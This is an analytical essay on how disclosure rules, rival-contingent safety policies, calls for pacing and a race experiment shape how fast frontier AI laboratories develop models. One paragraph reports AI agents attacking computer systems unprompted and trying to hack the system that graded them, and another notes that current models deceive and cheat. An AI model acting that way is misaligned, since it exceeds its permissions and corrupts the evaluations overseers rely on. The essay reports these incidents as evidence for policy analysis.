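Publishing research has a different effect from publishing test scores. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they all immediately published every finding about capabilities, they would take 69 months, the pace they would choose together. This is because no laboratory could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. According to the paper, though, real publication falls well short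 of this because it comes late, leaves things out and helps foreign rivals.

### What the rules of late 2026 require

Most required disclosure goes to officials, while the models mainly concern what rivals learn:

| Information | When the models favour telling rivals | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures after release | When a failure does great harm to others | Officials in California and the EU; rivals see little more than summaries |
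| Faults found in tests | When earlier release is good for the public, or coming second pays well | Auditors and government reviewers; rivals see what developers publish |
| Warnings | When rivals can check the evidence | Mainly other members of the Frontier Model Forum, voluntarily |
| Capability levels | When rivals are far apart, or small leads decide little | The US government before release, voluntarily; rivals mostly after release |

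The biggest mismatch concerns failures after release. Rivals need to know about a severe failure quickly to avoid repeating it, but California's yearly summaries will often come too late. An official who passed on the cause within days could prevent more harm, although developers would then have more reason to wait for each other.

Sharing test results with officials but not rivals avoids helping competitors launch sooner, and an official who can verify a fault can also make a warning credible. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access also lets officials look for harm before a product reaches the market, which the regulator in Figueroa and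 colleagues' model cannot do.

But officials can prevent a bad release only if they can act on what they find. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In its model, audits can lower the risk by improving safety work, but they do not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up.

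The US government has also kept its framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it, and Nolan reports that critics fear the secrecy could give some companies a head start. The arguments for keeping test results or capability levels from rivals do not apply to the framework, which contains neither. Reviewers do have reason to keep the exact test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

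## What developers and experimental subjects have done

If these forces are at work among AI developers, each should show up in their behaviour. A developer that free-rides should hold back a finished model until a rival's similar model has been in use for some time without a failure. Developers that race should release close together and cut their testing short. Developers that keep each other in check should slow down when their rivals do and speed up when they don't. However, each pattern could have other causes:

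| Force | Expected behaviour | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Followers wait for a leader's quiet period | The follower's model is not ready |
| Racing | Clustered releases and shorter testing | New chips reach everyone at once, or tests become faster |
| Restraint by observation | Developers slow down on condition that rivals do | Government pressure, or a wish to look responsible |

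In 2025 and 2026, leading developers wrote conditions about their rivals into their safety policies and called for joint slowdowns. There are some signs of racing, but hardly any of free-riding.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework it uses to manage severe risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

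Under this clause, a rival's release can be a reason for OpenAI to relax its safeguards, whereas a free-rider would respond by waiting and watching. The clause makes the most sense when a second release adds little danger, for example because another company's model already gives anyone the same dangerous help. If every developer had the same rule and followed it strictly, safeguards could fall towards those of the least careful company but not below them.

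*OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an article in The Decoder, mentions reports from about the same time that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Racing would explain this, but so would the changes OpenAI described in how it develops models. It said that it was now improving them more often, sometimes without major new training runs, and had built automated evaluations to keep up. Shorter reviews are worse only if they catch fewer unsafe models, which nobody outside the company can measure.

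Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the required protections before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that unilateral commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

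An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in certain situations involving its competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, its commitments on delay are as follows:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
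| All relevant competitors can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

(The third row follows from the other two. Separately, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safety measure if doing so would cost it no more than it cost the rival, but not necessarily to delay.)

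These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

The commitment in the first row closely resembles part of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which a leader that has gone far enough past the safety threshold pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. In that equilibrium, two level firms also both pause if they are not too far past the threshold, whereas Anthropic promises to delay in a close race only if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are being careful. Delaying also uses up the lead, so if Anthropic were three months ahead of rivals that kept working, this commitment would require it to delay for at most about three months.

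The policy sets a minimum. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. The old commitment was also less firm than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that the company had already warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

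A dispute with the US government soon showed how a rival can replace a company that holds back. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so refusing may have won it some customers. The dispute was about who could use existing models and for what, so it is only indirect evidence about decisions to release new models.

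### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it judged the model too good at cyberattacks. The University of Maryland paper *The Deferral Trap* reports that internal company documents described the model as Anthropic's most capable so far. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models.

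Anthropic gave up the chance to sell its best model widely, so racing does not explain this decision. The stated purpose was to give defenders time and had nothing to do with a rival's results, so free-riding does not explain it either. The reasoning still depends on rivals, because if nobody else had been expected to build such a model, defenders would have had no deadline and Anthropic could have held the model back indefinitely.

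The restricted release of Mythos also limited what rivals could learn from deployment. The system card gave them a great deal of information about tests, but the small number of users produced much less evidence from deployment than a public release would have. Anthropic kept using the model internally, so restricting the release did not remove the dangers of internal use.

A company that lacked the computing power to serve a large model to everyone would also offer it to a few important customers first. The length of the system card and the choice of partners fit Anthropic's explanation, but they do not rule out limited computing power as a second motive.

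### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in making models more capable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it would take regardless of what others did.

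This is what the models of restraint by observation would predict. A company that would lose ground by slowing down alone first takes a step to make promises easier to check, then asks for a joint slowdown. Rivals cannot see each other's unreleased models, but outside evaluators could help with this if other companies also let them in and trust their reports.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing. The executives' support is encouraging but weak evidence that they would slow down, because even an executive who planned to keep racing would have reason to support a proposal that could slow rivals.

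Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers now worry about. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Bostrom similarly argued for pausing only once a system exists and people can learn from examining it.

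Amodei went further in November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But Anthropic had already taken several steps on its own, including delaying pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files somebody would need to steal to copy it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

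Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also paused model launches and would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic imposed the delay and the wait on itself, so its restraint did not depend entirely on what its rivals did. But it sacrificed less than it would have by stopping completely, and Amodei wanted the law to make every developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

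The AI Futures Project's model implies that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it in place throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work, though Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

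The six-week delay may still have been worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only the estimated two to three days. In that case, it probably does not postpone useful ones by much either, so its value depends almost entirely on whether it makes the new model better aligned and harder to steal, which the estimate does not measure.

### Learning from a rival's failure

No developer in these cases said it was holding back to see how a rival's release turned out. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of its own tests. Microsoft's strategy of staying a few months behind the leaders was the closest to deliberate waiting, but the reason it gave was cost. This record therefore contains no documented case of the free-riding that the waiting games predict.

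That is only weak evidence against free-riding. A company that is waiting for a rival to take a risk has little reason to say so, and outsiders may assume its model isn't finished. The theory also predicts little waiting when developers compete for the same customers or their models differ enough. In the earlier example with separate markets and a 1.5% risk, developers waited for each other only when the correlation between their models was above about 0.65.

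Developers learn from each other's failures. One of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did little damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argues that every leading developer should act as if the incident had been its own, because similar but less serious ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

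This is learning from bad news, on the assumption that rival models are very similar. But Anthropic was not free-riding, since it had not been holding back to see how OpenAI's agents would behave. The incident also seems to have happened during an evaluation rather than ordinary customer use, so developers may learn about serious faults from each other before release as well as after.

### Other reasons for caution

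Developers may also slow down for reasons that have little to do with competition or safety. One stated aim of the pretraining delay was security, which serves a company's commercial interests as well as the public interest. A thief who copied a model's weights would get the results of expensive research almost for free, so even a developer that cared only about profit might delay training until it could protect the weights.

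The delay might also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Outside evaluators could settle the question if they saw how Anthropic used its computing power before and during the delay.

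Anthropic also had commercial reasons to appear careful. In June 2026 it called on leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, days after reportedly filing to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Later that month, Amodei proposed stricter rules for advanced AI. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for pacing in September. A joint slowdown tends to suit the leading company, which can stay ahead without having to develop faster than its rivals.

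The calls to slow down are therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a worried company and a merely ambitious one could both have made them. Actions that put the company at a disadvantage, such as the pretraining delay if it was real, are better evidence. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic first sold them, though a good reputation could still help the company with customers, staff and lawmakers.

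Amodei uses reputation to influence competitors. In his November essay, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates have mentioned it. If he is right, one company's caution can spread without an agreement or a threat. But the evidence is his own account, and he admits that being ahead, which gives Anthropic more influence, also speeds up the whole field.

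The US government imposed some delays. It used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The blog post *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) also refers to the government pulling Fable 5 in June. Such delays are not evidence of whether competition makes developers cautious. The threat of government action could also lead a company to hold back voluntarily, and calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington when Amodei announced the delay.

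Knowing everyone's motives would still not show whether developers release too much or too little. In the opening example, the same developer was too cautious if a failure caused total harm of 200 and too reckless if it caused 1,000, but an outsider would see the same decisions in both cases. The record also comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish extensively about their decisions. A developer that quietly cut corners would leave much less evidence.

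### A race between paid participants

In an experiment, the researchers set the payoffs, so they can compare participants' choices with the ones that would have been best for them. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

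Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

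The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same danger, but losers faced none. These rules imply the following average earnings for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
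|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe earned slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so choosing Unsafe was no mistake. When it was 60% or 90%, both players did much better by always choosing Safe. Yet participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group, 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups, and 58% overall. Judged by joint earnings, they were far too reckless when the risk was high.

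Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe because a small lead was enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the prize with only a 6.7% risk of a setback. That player could expect about 103 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe and sharing the prize.

Neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions held up. Participants did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, though a 10% group added later did choose it more often than the other two. Attitudes to risk did not predict Unsafe choices either. The researchers measured these attitudes by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This suggests that people don't need an unusual taste for risk to act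 recklessly in a race, although a single choice between gambles is a crude measure.

The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing their main results, and in the regression they had planned beforehand, the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

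The evidence for the paper's headline finding, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. A player's position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four main regressions that include it, and only barely (p = 0.048). In that regression, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

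The experiment tests only some of the forces that act on AI developers. Participants knew the size of the risk from the start, so they could not learn about it from their opponents and had no reason to free-ride. A setback hurt the player who suffered it but not the rival or the public, and participants played for just a few pounds.

The rules also encouraged trailing players to choose Unsafe. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn 1.4 units more in every round. An AI developer that has fallen behind does not have this protection, because its model can still fail and harm the company and other people.
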